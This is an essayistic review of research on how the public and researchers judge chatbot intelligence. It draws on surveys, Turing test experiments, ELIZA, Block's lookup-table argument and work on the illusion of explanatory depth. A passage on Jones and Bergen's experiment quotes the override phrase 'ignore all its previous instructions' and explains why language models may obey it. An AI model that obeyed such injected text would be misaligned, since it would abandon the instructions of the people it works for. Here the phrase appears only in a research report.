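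Rainie reports that 39% of respondents say their main LLM acts like it can think and reason at least some of the time, and 69% say it does so "at least a small amount of the time." Because the question was about how the model *acts*, even someone who firmly doubts that LLMs can think or reason could answer yes.

Most American adults do not know how chatbots produce their answers. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses public data from a poll of 2,301 American adults, which the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research conducted in August 2025. Of those polled, 45% thought that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses and 6% that a human writes the answer. Only 28% chose the accurate option, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%, so using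 a chatbot apparently doesn't teach people how it works.

The database answer is understandable, because many chatbots can search for documents before they reply, and links under an answer give users some reason to think the chatbot looked it up. Even then, the model writes the reply itself and can get it wrong. Mishra worries that people who think chatbots use a database will trust the answers too much. This is plausible, but his analysis doesn't test it, or show whether these people consider chatbots more or less intelligent than other people do.

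People also think of different things when they hear "AI". In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology they think of first. About three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8% mentioned robots and science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or LLMs. A few named search engines or the internet in general. If a pollster asks whether "AI" is intelligent, some people will be judging ChatGPT and others science fiction robots. Researchers in the survey by Højer and colleagues, by contrast, knew that the question was about LLMs.

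Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 American adults in April 2026 for *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*. They found that 89% had interacted with an AI agent that seemed socially intelligent to them, and nearly all of these had a chatbot in mind. When participants described in their own words what makes an agent socially intelligent, they most often mentioned handling a conversation well, sounding human, being aware of the context and recognising emotions. Lay people in Sternberg's studies also treated getting on with others as a main part of human intelligence, so a chatbot that converses well meets a lay standard that experts in testing seldom mention. The list of criteria that Højer and colleagues gave researchers did not include social ability either, though some of the 35 people who added their own criteria mentioned it.

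Participants were more cautious about intentions, splitting almost evenly on whether current agents act with purpose and follow intentions of their own. This ability was the least closely related to whether they thought agents socially intelligent. *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, by the research company Verasight, reports a similar division in a September 2025 poll, in which 47% of 353 adults thought their main assistant probably or definitely has no intentions and 37% thought it does. Many lay people seem able to call a machine socially intelligent without believing that it has intentions.

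Mathur and colleagues do not offer the 89% as an estimate of national opinion. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and half of the participants used a chatbot every day. Everyone had read a definition of social intelligence before answering. When the same people rated the general statement that current AI agents have social intelligence, only 63.5% agreed. A change of wording within the same session therefore moved the result by about 25 points, more than the gap between 49% and 29%.

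### The same questions for both groups

A survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, comes closest to a direct comparison. In May 2024 they put the same questions to 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and to a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. The questions were about subjective experience, which they defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. A machine might be highly intelligent without having subjective experience, but some people connect the two, including the 35% of researchers in the other survey who counted consciousness as relevant to intelligence.

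Researchers and the public gave similar forecasts about subjective experience in AI systems, with no significant difference overall. The median researcher put the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. For 2034 the medians were 25% and 30%, and for 2100 they were 70% and 60%. The public gave a higher chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience, with a median of 25% against 10% among researchers.

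The public and researchers differed more clearly over which abilities require subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI system would need it to perform at human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no ability on the list that a majority of researchers thought required it. If a machine counsels patients as well as a therapist does, a lay person who thinks the job requires experience has to decide either that the machine feels something or that it isn't really doing the job, while a researcher who thinks the job requires no experience can accept the success and leave the question of feeling open. If systems keep taking on work of this kind, the two groups' forecasts, which were similar in 2024, may diverge.

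The researchers were experts in AI, but publishing at an AI conference requires no training in the philosophy or neuroscience of consciousness, so both groups were lay people on much of this questionnaire. That might partly explain why their forecasts were so similar. Specialists in consciousness might have answered differently from both.

Dreksler and colleagues also varied the wording, asking some respondents for the probability for a given year and others for the year matching a given probability. The typical forecasts did not differ significantly between the versions, but the more confident ones were not very consistent. The public gave a median chance of 60% for 2100 when asked for a probability, but a median year of 2075 for a 90% chance when asked for a year. Respondents asked for a year could not answer "never", which probably made their dates earlier.

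### Why 49% and 29% cannot be subtracted

The Elon poll used a comparison ("smarter than you"), while the survey by Højer and colleagues used a yes-or-no label ("intelligent"). A researcher can consistently believe that a chatbot knows more tenancy law than she does but isn't intelligent, and a lay user can believe that it is intelligent but less so than he is. Comparing the two results therefore requires guessing which poll answers imply "intelligent". Counting only "smarter" gives 49%, adding "about as smart" gives 67%, and also adding "a little less smart" gives 76%. The gap between the public and the researchers would then be 20, 38 or 47 points, and the data don't show which is right.

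Whether people say a machine is "smarter than me" also depends on their opinion of themselves. Two people with the same view of a chatbot can answer differently because one is more confident in his own abilities. If researchers rate themselves highly, they would say "smarter than me" less often than the public, even if both groups agreed about the machine.

Elon's respondents could say they didn't know, and 14% did. Excluding them raises the 49% to 57%. The researchers had to choose from four options, two on each side, and several complained that they wanted to answer "it depends". Nobody knows how many of the 40% who merely disagreed would have chosen a middle option.

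Differences between the samples also make the two figures hard to compare. The Elon poll's 49% covers only LLM users, who were 52% of American adults. Among all adults, the share who thought the models smarter could have been anywhere from about 25%, if no non-users thought so, to about 73%, if all of them did. The low end is below the researchers' 29%. The true share surely lies well inside that range, but the poll doesn't show where. The pollsters drew a random sample, so the 49% has a margin of error of about five points. The 29% comes from volunteers, so the usual margin of error doesn't apply, and the unknown bias could be larger than five points.

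The two groups may have been judging different products. Lay users were asked about the models they use themselves, and four in five of them had only free versions. Researchers were judging "current LLM-based systems" in general.

Timing matters least for this pair, since the researchers answered between November 2024 and January 2025 and the lay users in late January. It matters much more for other pairs, such as the researchers' 29% and the 63.5% from April 2026. Those figures reflect opinions of quite different machines, because METR's time horizon grew more than tenfold in between.

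None of this shows that the public and researchers agree. The wording could obscure a real difference, which might be larger than twenty points or in the opposite direction.

For a proper comparison, researchers would ask both groups identical questions within the same few weeks, as Dreksler and colleagues did. Researchers would also draw the experts at random from a defined list, such as recent authors in a field, and separate specialists in machine learning from specialists in human intelligence. The lay sample would include people who never use chatbots. Detecting a ten-point difference reliably would require roughly 400 people in each group, more than Højer and colleagues had across all their fields combined.

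Everyone would also have to judge the same thing. The organisers could name a particular system or, better, show all respondents the same record of its work, such as the lease, the tenant's questions and the letter the chatbot drafted. They could then randomly assign half of each group to answer "Is it intelligent?" and the other half to answer "Is it smarter than you?", to measure the effect of the wording. Everyone should have a "don't know" option.

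The questionnaire would be most useful if it asked separately whether the system is intelligent and what it can do. For the second question, it could ask how many of twelve new leases the system would handle correctly. If the two groups disagreed about whether the system is intelligent but predicted the same score, they would be disagreeing mainly about what "intelligent" means.

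## How knowing the way a machine works changes the verdict

The tenant judged the chatbot by the letter it wrote, while her brother judged it by what he knew about how engineers build such systems. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, described this kind of disagreement in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself (quoted in Gonçalves, 2025, *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*). If we can explain and predict what it does, we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence. One person may therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

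Turing did not say which of the two men is right. The first may simply be fooled. But some philosophers read Turing as treating intelligence somewhat like colour or beauty, where part of what the word means is how a thing strikes ordinary observers under suitable conditions. On this reading, the second man hasn't corrected the first, because someone who knows the rules is no longer an ordinary observer. Still, Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" with a Gallup poll and proposed an experiment instead.

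### Why Turing wanted judges who were not experts

The 1948 version of the experiment used chess. One person played against both another person and a "paper machine", a human following written rules by hand, as a computer would. Turing said he had tried something like this, and the player might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent was which. The 1950 version, now known as the Turing test, replaced chess with typed conversation on almost any topic. A judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human, and then decides which is which.

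Turing wanted average people as judges, and later specified that they should not be machine experts. Gonçalves gives two reasons. First, Turing expected experts to explain away a machine's intelligence as soon as they saw how it worked. Second, he expected that by the end of the century "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and only ordinary judges could show that this had happened. The second reason is more interpretive than the first, since Turing did not connect his choice of judges to that forecast.

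Expert judges would also cause a practical problem, because they might recognise a machine by a technical quirk that has nothing to do with intelligence.

### The ELIZA effect

Lay judges have the opposite weakness. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for keywords. When it found one, it cut the sentence up according to a template, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put a fragment into a stock reply. A user who typed that her landlord was making her miserable might be asked about her landlord making her miserable. If ELIZA found no keyword, it could reply with a neutral phrase, such as a request to go on. The therapist role was a clever choice because a therapist can answer almost anything with a question and needn't know any facts.

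Some users believed ELIZA understood them, and the tendency to credit a machine with more understanding than its workings support became known as the ELIZA effect. People who reply fluently and to the point have usually understood what we said, so we infer the same of a machine without asking whether it could have produced the reply without understanding. ELIZA did produce its replies that way, and a question that depended on the content of a lease would have quickly shown this.

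Weizenbaum wrote in the 1966 paper that once someone explains a program's workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". Just knowing that ELIZA was a program did not have the same effect. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. *The Embodied Hijack* cites more recent experiments in which people kept attributing minds to artificial systems after researchers told them the systems were artificial.

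Gonçalves argues that Weizenbaum also changed the question. Turing asked whether a machine could learn enough to hold its own in conversation, and he wanted to exclude machines built specially to fool the judge. Weizenbaum asked how little machinery it takes to fool people. ELIZA's success is good evidence about people but almost no evidence about whether a machine could pass the test as Turing meant it.

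### The AI effect

The AI effect is the opposite error, in which a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. People do the task by thinking, so they assume it requires thought. Then an engineer builds a machine that does it and explains how the machine works. Each step is a comparison or a sum, which doesn't look like thinking, so people conclude that the task never required intelligence.

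Explaining how a machine works in small mechanical steps doesn't show that it lacks intelligence. A complete account of a chess master's brain would also consist of steps that don't look like thinking, such as cells passing signals to one another. If such an explanation were enough to rule out intelligence, neuroscience would eventually rule it out for people too.

Chess is the standard example. According to Gonçalves, Turing was content with it as a first test until 1949, when critics dismissed it as unimpressive because it follows rules. Two of them, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, demanded a command of human language instead. The critics discounted chess before any computer could play a decent game. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining some 200 million positions a second, and many people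 concluded that chess was only calculation. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered Go, which enthusiasts had often described as a game of intuition.

Language came next. Gonçalves asks who, before LLMs, would have claimed that learning and using language requires no intelligence. The same change may be happening with mathematics. Mint reported in 2026 that Alpöge had found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Anyone who said in 2024 that original mathematics takes intelligence has had to decide what to say about that proof.

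People are sometimes right to give a task less weight as a test of intelligence. They valued chess as a test because they assumed that anything good at chess would be good at much else. Deep Blue could only play chess, which showed that the assumption was false and that there was a shortcut to playing well without broader ability. The same argument is harder to make about a system that reads leases, writes programs and helps to prove theorems, because it would need either a separate shortcut for each task or one that works for all of them. The obvious candidate for a single shortcut is recall of an enormous training text, which is what the tenant's brother suspects.

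When someone thinks less of a test after a machine passes it, we can tell whether they have made a discovery or an excuse by asking what they learned besides the machine's success. Learning that Deep Blue could not play draughts was a reason to think less of chess as a test of intelligence, but learning only that it ran on a computer was not.

### Whether knowing about AI helps people to spot a machine

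*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes an experiment in which 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants took turns as judges and as the human whom the judge had to identify. Each judge messaged a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes. The researchers told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With those instructions, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. They chose ELIZA, which the researchers included to check that judges were paying attention, in 23%.

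When they were not given a role to play, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%. The role looks rather like the special coaching Turing wanted to exclude. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that a chatbot with none would fail trivially, by admitting to being a chatbot. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but the models did not work out for themselves how to seem human, even when the researchers told them they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge.

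Because five minutes is short, the researchers repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games, and ELIZA won 17%.

Judges who said they knew more about LLMs or used chatbots more often were not consistently more accurate, in either the short or the long conversations. In an earlier experiment, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that judges who knew more about LLMs or had played more games were more accurate. The best version of GPT-4 in that experiment passed as human in about 50% of its games, against 66% for real people, so there was still a difference for a knowledgeable judge to notice. Perhaps newer models given a good persona no longer leave many clues. But the experiments also differed in design, and the 2023 players were visitors to a public website,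 who may have included more enthusiasts.

We can't learn much about real experts from either experiment. In the 2026 experiment, the judges rated their own knowledge, and a sample of undergraduates and online workers probably included few people who build language models. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology to see whether anyone can reliably tell the difference.

Limited evidence suggests that knowing how language models work helps judges identify them. The most accurate judges typed something bizarre or used a "jailbreak", such as telling the other party to ignore all its previous instructions. A person would find this odd, but a language model may follow the order because it receives its instructions and the judge's messages as much the same kind of text. Few judges tried this, and those who did may have been better judges in general. Most made small talk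 (61% of games) or asked about feelings, opinions and experiences (50%). Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, the latter perhaps because models are trained on a great deal of writing about human experiences.

The judges behind the 73% were also asked who was human, not who was intelligent, and questions of knowledge or reasoning came up in only 12% of games. Some voted for ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so its 23% does not measure the ELIZA effect alone. Ignorance was one of the better signs of a real person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the issue is no longer "raw brainpower" and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. What the judges did gives him a reason to say so besides the machine's success, though a sceptic could call his view the AI effect applied to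 the Turing test.

### Knowing more about AI, and using it more

Turing's second man had found out the rules, and the closest thing to a study of such people comes from marketing research. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested people's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions and then asked how willing they were to use it. Those who knew less tended to be more willing. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

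The executives were wrong about most of the tasks studied. Among 1,006 people chosen to represent the American population, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI were more willing to have an AI create a recipe, train new employees or make up a funny story. They were also more likely to agree that AI seems magical, and this sense statistically accounted for part of their greater willingness. Tully and colleagues give the example of predicting how funny a joke is. Someone who knows little about AI may think a system needs a sense of humour to do this and be amazed that it seems to have one, while someone who knows more sees that patterns in data could be enough.

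If that explanation is right, the difference should disappear for tasks that nobody thinks of as distinctly human. In another of their experiments, it reversed for tasks that people associate with abilities shared by humans and machines. People who knew more about AI were more willing to hand these tasks over to it.

In a survey, 1,000 people rated AI's ability to do seven tasks, such as composing a song, driving a car and writing a news article. People who knew less about AI found it more magical and felt more awe and fear, but they rated it as less capable. The differences were small. Someone who got two or three more of the 17 questions about AI right than another person would, on average, rate its capability less than a fifth of a point higher on a seven-point scale, and its magic about a third of a point lower.

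Knowing more about how the machine works therefore seems to make people less amazed by it but also make them expect slightly more of it. On this evidence, the tenant's brother is unusual, since he is unimpressed by the chatbot and also expects it to fail on difficult leases.

Tully and colleagues measured knowledge but did not change it, so people who were never very impressed by AI may have been more inclined to study it. Their tests also included questions on where companies use AI and how governments regulate it, so someone with a high score may not be able to explain how a chatbot produces a sentence.

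People can use a chatbot without knowing how it works. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences and how often they used it. According to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to it, and people who used it more attributed more. Colombatto told Imprint, a student newspaper, that she had expected the reverse, because frequent users might come to see the chatbot as a tool. She also said the causal direction is unknown. Using ChatGPT may make it seem conscious, or people who already think it is conscious may enjoy talking to it more.

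The two-thirds figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports a split of 67% to 33%, but the 67% includes everyone who chose anything above 1 on a scale from 1 (clearly not conscious) to 100 (clearly conscious). Someone who thought consciousness very unlikely, like the typical member of the public in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, could easily have been counted in Colombatto and Fleming's two-thirds.

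Consciousness is different from intelligence. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had people rate ChatGPT on twenty mental states, and separated the ten that concern intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, from the ten that concern experience, such as fear and relief. A user might well give ChatGPT high marks for planning and none for fear.

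The two lines of research don't necessarily conflict, even though familiarity seems to make people less impressed in one and more impressed in the other. Tully and colleagues measured knowledge, while Colombatto and Fleming measured use, and people who use AI often don't necessarily know more about it. In the Searchlight poll, regular users were no better than anyone else at saying how a chatbot produces its answers. Among 401 online workers, Tully and colleagues found that those who knew less about AI had used it more often in the previous six months. So frequent users may attribute more consciousness to ChatGPT partly because, on average, they know less about it. A survey that measured knowledge, use and attributed consciousness in the same people could check this.

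Technical knowledge does not always prevent the ELIZA effect. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that the company's conversational system LaMDA was sentient, based on how it discussed emotions, morality and itself. He knew that he was talking to a program. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites the case as evidence that people with technical expertise can also confuse fluent talk with consciousness, though one case is weak evidence about engineers in general.

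### Whether knowing the mechanism should lower the verdict

The evidence so far concerns how knowing the way a machine works affects people's judgements of it, not whether it should. It clearly should when that knowledge reveals failures that a pleasant conversation would hide. Anyone who has read ELIZA's rules, for example, can tell without testing it that it will never find a deadline in a lease. Likewise, if the brother's knowledge of language models lets him predict which leases the chatbot will get wrong, that knowledge should count too, and he and his sister can check his predictions.

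The philosopher Ned Block asked whether the mechanism would still matter if the machine never failed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) he imagined a machine that answers from a gigantic table. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever somebody types.
2. A typed conversation of limited length, say an hour, can go in only a finite number of ways, because there are only so many characters and people can type only so fast.
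3. In principle, then, a large enough team could write down every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
4. A machine could store the list. When a judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that message and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds a conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far, and continues in the same way.
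5. This machine would give sensible replies for the full hour, so by the definition in step 1 it is intelligent.
6. But all it does is search and copy. Whatever intelligence its replies show belongs to the people who wrote the list.
7. The definition is therefore wrong, and whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies.

Block said that his machine had the intelligence of a toaster. He claimed only that the way it worked wasn't enough for intelligence, not that a machine must work like a brain to be intelligent.

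The usual objection is that nobody could build the machine. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, a message could be up to 300 characters long. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, fairly ordinary messages of that length. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few for the table to cover even the judge's first message. Turing discussed the idea with the mathematician Max Newman in a 1952 radio broadcast, and some readers take his test to apply only to machines that could actually exist.

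This objection to Block is weaker than it looks. He was attacking a definition, which a single possible counterexample can refute, however impractical it is. Step 6 is more vulnerable because it relies on our intuition about a machine larger than the universe, and we have no particular reason to trust our intuitions about such machines. Still, most people who follow the argument to step 6 seem to share the intuition, and it is hard to say what part of the table would do the thinking.

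If Block is right, the brother is entitled to care about the mechanism even when the letter is perfect. But to justify his conclusion, he also has to show that a language model resembles the table in the respect that matters. The table's size is evidence against this. LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of 405 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than 10⁹⁰. It can't have stored a reply to every message, so it must have some way of producing replies to new ones. It may still depend heavily on recalled fragments, and experiments are needed to determine how heavily.

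"It only predicts words" describes the goal a network was trained for, but not how the network meets it. Engineers choose the goal, and a training procedure then adjusts the network's numbers little by little so that its predictions improve. Nobody writes the method that the finished network uses. For example, a letter might state that a tenancy ends on 30 April, that the tenant must give two months' notice, and that she must therefore write by a certain date. A network could predict that date because it had memorised a nearly identical letter, or by doing something that amounts to counting back two months. Both would improve its score in training, so knowing the goal doesn't tell us which it learned.

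For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using lists of moves from earlier games. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. They could still read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. Saying that the network "only predicts moves" accurately describes its training but leaves out that it learned to keep track of the board.

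An Othello network is much simpler than a chatbot, and keeping track of a board may not count as understanding. The reply establishes only that the brother's expertise in how engineers train such systems doesn't by itself tell him whether the chatbot understood the lease.

It also means that he is not quite like Turing's second man, who could explain *and predict* the machine's behaviour. Someone with ELIZA's rules and enough patience could work out its next reply by hand, but the brother couldn't predict a sentence of the chatbot's letter from what he knows about training. His sister, who treats the chatbot as a helpful assistant that wants to solve her problem, might well predict it better. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out the argument that if we predict a system well by crediting it with beliefs and goals, the best explanation may be that it has something like them.

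The argument is somewhat persuasive, but a role can be predictable too. A judge could probably have predicted many of GPT-4.5's messages by assuming they came from a shy young person who liked slang, although no such person existed.

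## Why almost everyone feels able to judge intelligence

Few people without training would correct an engineer about how a reactor slows down neutrons, but many will tell an AI researcher whether a chatbot is intelligent, even if they have never studied human reasoning. Everyone has a mind, judges other people's every day and has used words like "clever" since childhood, while hardly anyone has comparable experience of reactors.

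Some of this confidence is justified. A manager who hires people because they seem bright finds out within months whether they can do the job, and after twenty such hires he may be a fair judge of candidates. But he can learn which people will cope without learning how they do it. This hardly matters with people, because someone who drafts a good letter can usually also keep track of a date. A machine may have one ability without the other, so judging it takes some knowledge of how it works, which the manager never needed for his candidates.

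Familiarity probably leads to confident claims gradually. When we deal with something often and it mostly does what we expect, we assume we know how it works. Nobody asks us to explain it, so we don't find out that we can't. When the subject comes up, we speak as firmly as we would about things we do know.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* attributes the second of these steps partly to an ambiguity in asking how something works. A person who asks how a wireless speaker works generally wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not about radio waves. Someone who can operate a thing may therefore think they have explained it. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) applies the idea to AI. It suggests, without giving data, that after weeks with an assistant, users may feel that they know how it thinks and ignore any explanation offered, though their intuitions rest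 on superficial patterns.

The words we use for programs make the mistake easier. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that once we say a program is "reading" a text, we may assume it does something much like human reading. The tenant would say that the chatbot read her lease, and because she has read leases herself, she feels she knows what it did.

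### The illusion of explanatory depth

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people gave lower ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener, and wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

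The drop is usually modest. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, used a similar procedure with about a hundred people, half of whom rated their understanding of devices and half their understanding of mental disorders. The average rating fell from 3.59, near the middle of the scale, to 3.03, with a larger fall for devices. The effect is fairly reliable, though. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants.

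People judge some kinds of knowledge much better. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) report in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that the illusion was absent for procedures, such as how to cook pasta, and much smaller for facts and stories, such as national capitals and film plots. People notice at once when they can't name a capital, and a cook soon finds out whether the pasta is edible. They rarely get such clear feedback on their understanding of causal mechanisms.

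Rozenblit and Keil linked the illusion to three conditions, and intelligence seems to meet all of them. First, people confuse what they can see with what they could reproduce from memory, and anyone thinking about intelligence has a working example available. Second, intelligence can be explained at many levels with no obvious place to stop, so "she's quick" can pass for an explanation when a psychologist would want several more layers. Third, people seldom have to explain intelligence. Parents call children bright for years without anyone asking them what happens in a bright child's head during a sum.

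It is unclear what the falling ratings mean. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered experiments in which trying to explain one thing, such as a zip, also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood something unrelated, such as how snow forms. Finding a gap in their knowledge of zips can't directly account for the lower rating on snow. Explaining may make people more modest in general, or they may read the question more strictly the second time. In that second case, the first rating was an honest answer to an easier question, and the mistake comes later, when someone relies on a loose understanding to support a claim that needs a stricter one.

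### Tests on chatbots and minds

Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, tested the illusion in the spring of 2023 on 170 students who weren't majoring in computer science. The students first rated their understanding of how ChatGPT works at an average of 4.17 out of 7. Eighty of them then wrote a step-by-step account of how it selects, verifies and words its answers, and their ratings fell. The other ninety read a university's warning against submitting AI-generated text, and their ratings rose even though the warning didn't explain how ChatGPT works.

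About 36% of the students' written explanations described what ChatGPT does or how to use it rather than how it works, for instance "I ask it questions and it answers me." The researchers also excluded anyone who gave no explanation or a nonsensical one. This was reasonable, but it removed people from only one of the two groups, and those people may well have had the most to discover.

The students who had lowered their ratings were as willing as before to submit the chatbot's text as their own. Elsayed and Verheyen suggest the students may not care how it works as long as it is useful. Their paper also cites Sloman and Vives (2022), who found that explaining a policy softened people's opinions when they judged it by its consequences, but not when it touched on values they held sacred. People who admit they can't explain how a chatbot works may therefore keep their judgment of it, especially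 if that judgment expresses a conviction about what makes humans special.

Asking a chatbot how something works may strengthen the illusion of understanding it. In an experiment with 102 students, *Overconfidence without Understanding* found that explanations from a version of ChatGPT increased this illusion. Earlier research had found the same for explanations people looked up online.

The evidence on human minds is less direct because it concerns mental disorders, but one result from Zeveney and Marsh bears closely on how people talk about intelligence. In their second experiment, people who tried to explain disorders such as depression lowered their ratings of their own understanding from 2.98 to 2.31. People who only listed as many characteristics of each disorder as they could did not (2.97 before, 3.02 after). Conversations about intelligence consist mostly of such lists. A person can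 say that a clever colleague reasons well, speaks clearly and admits mistakes, as the lay people in Sternberg's studies did, without running into anything they can't explain.

People also think they understand human decisions better than a machine's. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants, who had an illusion of understanding how doctors make medical decisions. This illusion led them to believe they understood a doctor's decision better than an algorithm's, which made them more reluctant to use the algorithm. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) proposes that people project their own intuitions about how they would decide onto other people more than onto algorithms.

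If so, a comparison between a person and a chatbot starts from unequal knowledge of the two. When the brother objects that the chatbot "only predicts words", he assumes that he knows roughly what his sister does when she writes a letter. He may know very little about that, though he knows a good deal about how the chatbot produces its words.

### What introspection leaves out

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that having a mind tells us much less about how minds work than we suppose. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost all denied that it had affected their choice.

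Yet people answer such questions fluently. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they ask themselves what would plausibly cause such a response and report that, without observing the process itself. On this view, people are right about themselves only when the true cause happens to be a plausible one.

Another of their studies supports this more directly. Students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported. But 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and the other students, who were shown the passage afterwards, predicted much the same effect. The readers' access to their own reactions seems to have added nothing to what an outsider would have guessed.

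Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also reported that their own predictions were no better than their subjects' accounts. Some shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. The studies tested reports made seconds or minutes afterwards, which leaves open whether people could do better while they are still thinking.

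Psychologists argued for years about whether people can report their own mental processes. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, presents Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of the opposed positions on introspection. Ericsson and Simon defended the reports people give when thinking aloud during a task, provided they say what is passing through their minds and don't try to explain it. Other critics objected to some of Nisbett and Wilson's statistics and complained that they had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. The strongest version of Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion probably goes too far, but a more modest version, that people often can't tell what influenced a judgement, is enough to undermine the idea that having intelligence makes everyone an expert on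 it.

An everyday example, which Nisbett and Wilson took from the psychologist George Miller, is recalling your mother's maiden name. People give the name at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can say only that it came to them. This means that nobody can establish the difference between human memory and a chatbot's by looking inward, though it doesn't make the two similar.

### Moravec's paradox

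People tend to misjudge how hard a task is when they are unaware of how they do it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around was difficult or impossible. The usual explanation for this, now known as Moravec's paradox, is that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so we do them without effort or awareness, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and we notice its steps.

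Experts made this mistake too. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists it among the fallacies that have led AI researchers to expect success too soon. Mitchell reads Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, as holding that one could understand cognition without worrying about unconscious perception. She thinks the field kept being disappointed because researchers, like everyone else, are largely unaware of how complex their own thinking is. Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, made the same point: "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best."

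Later results only partly fit this pattern. Mitchell named making sense of what we see, holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement as things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines. Jones and Bergen's Turing test experiments showed that conversation is no longer among the hardest.

Robots' movement has improved more slowly. Humanoid robots now do some carrying and packing in factories, so Moravec's phrase "difficult or impossible" is out of date, but a production line is much more orderly than a crowded pavement. AI systems have advanced much further in mathematics than in movement, so Moravec's contrast is still recognisable.

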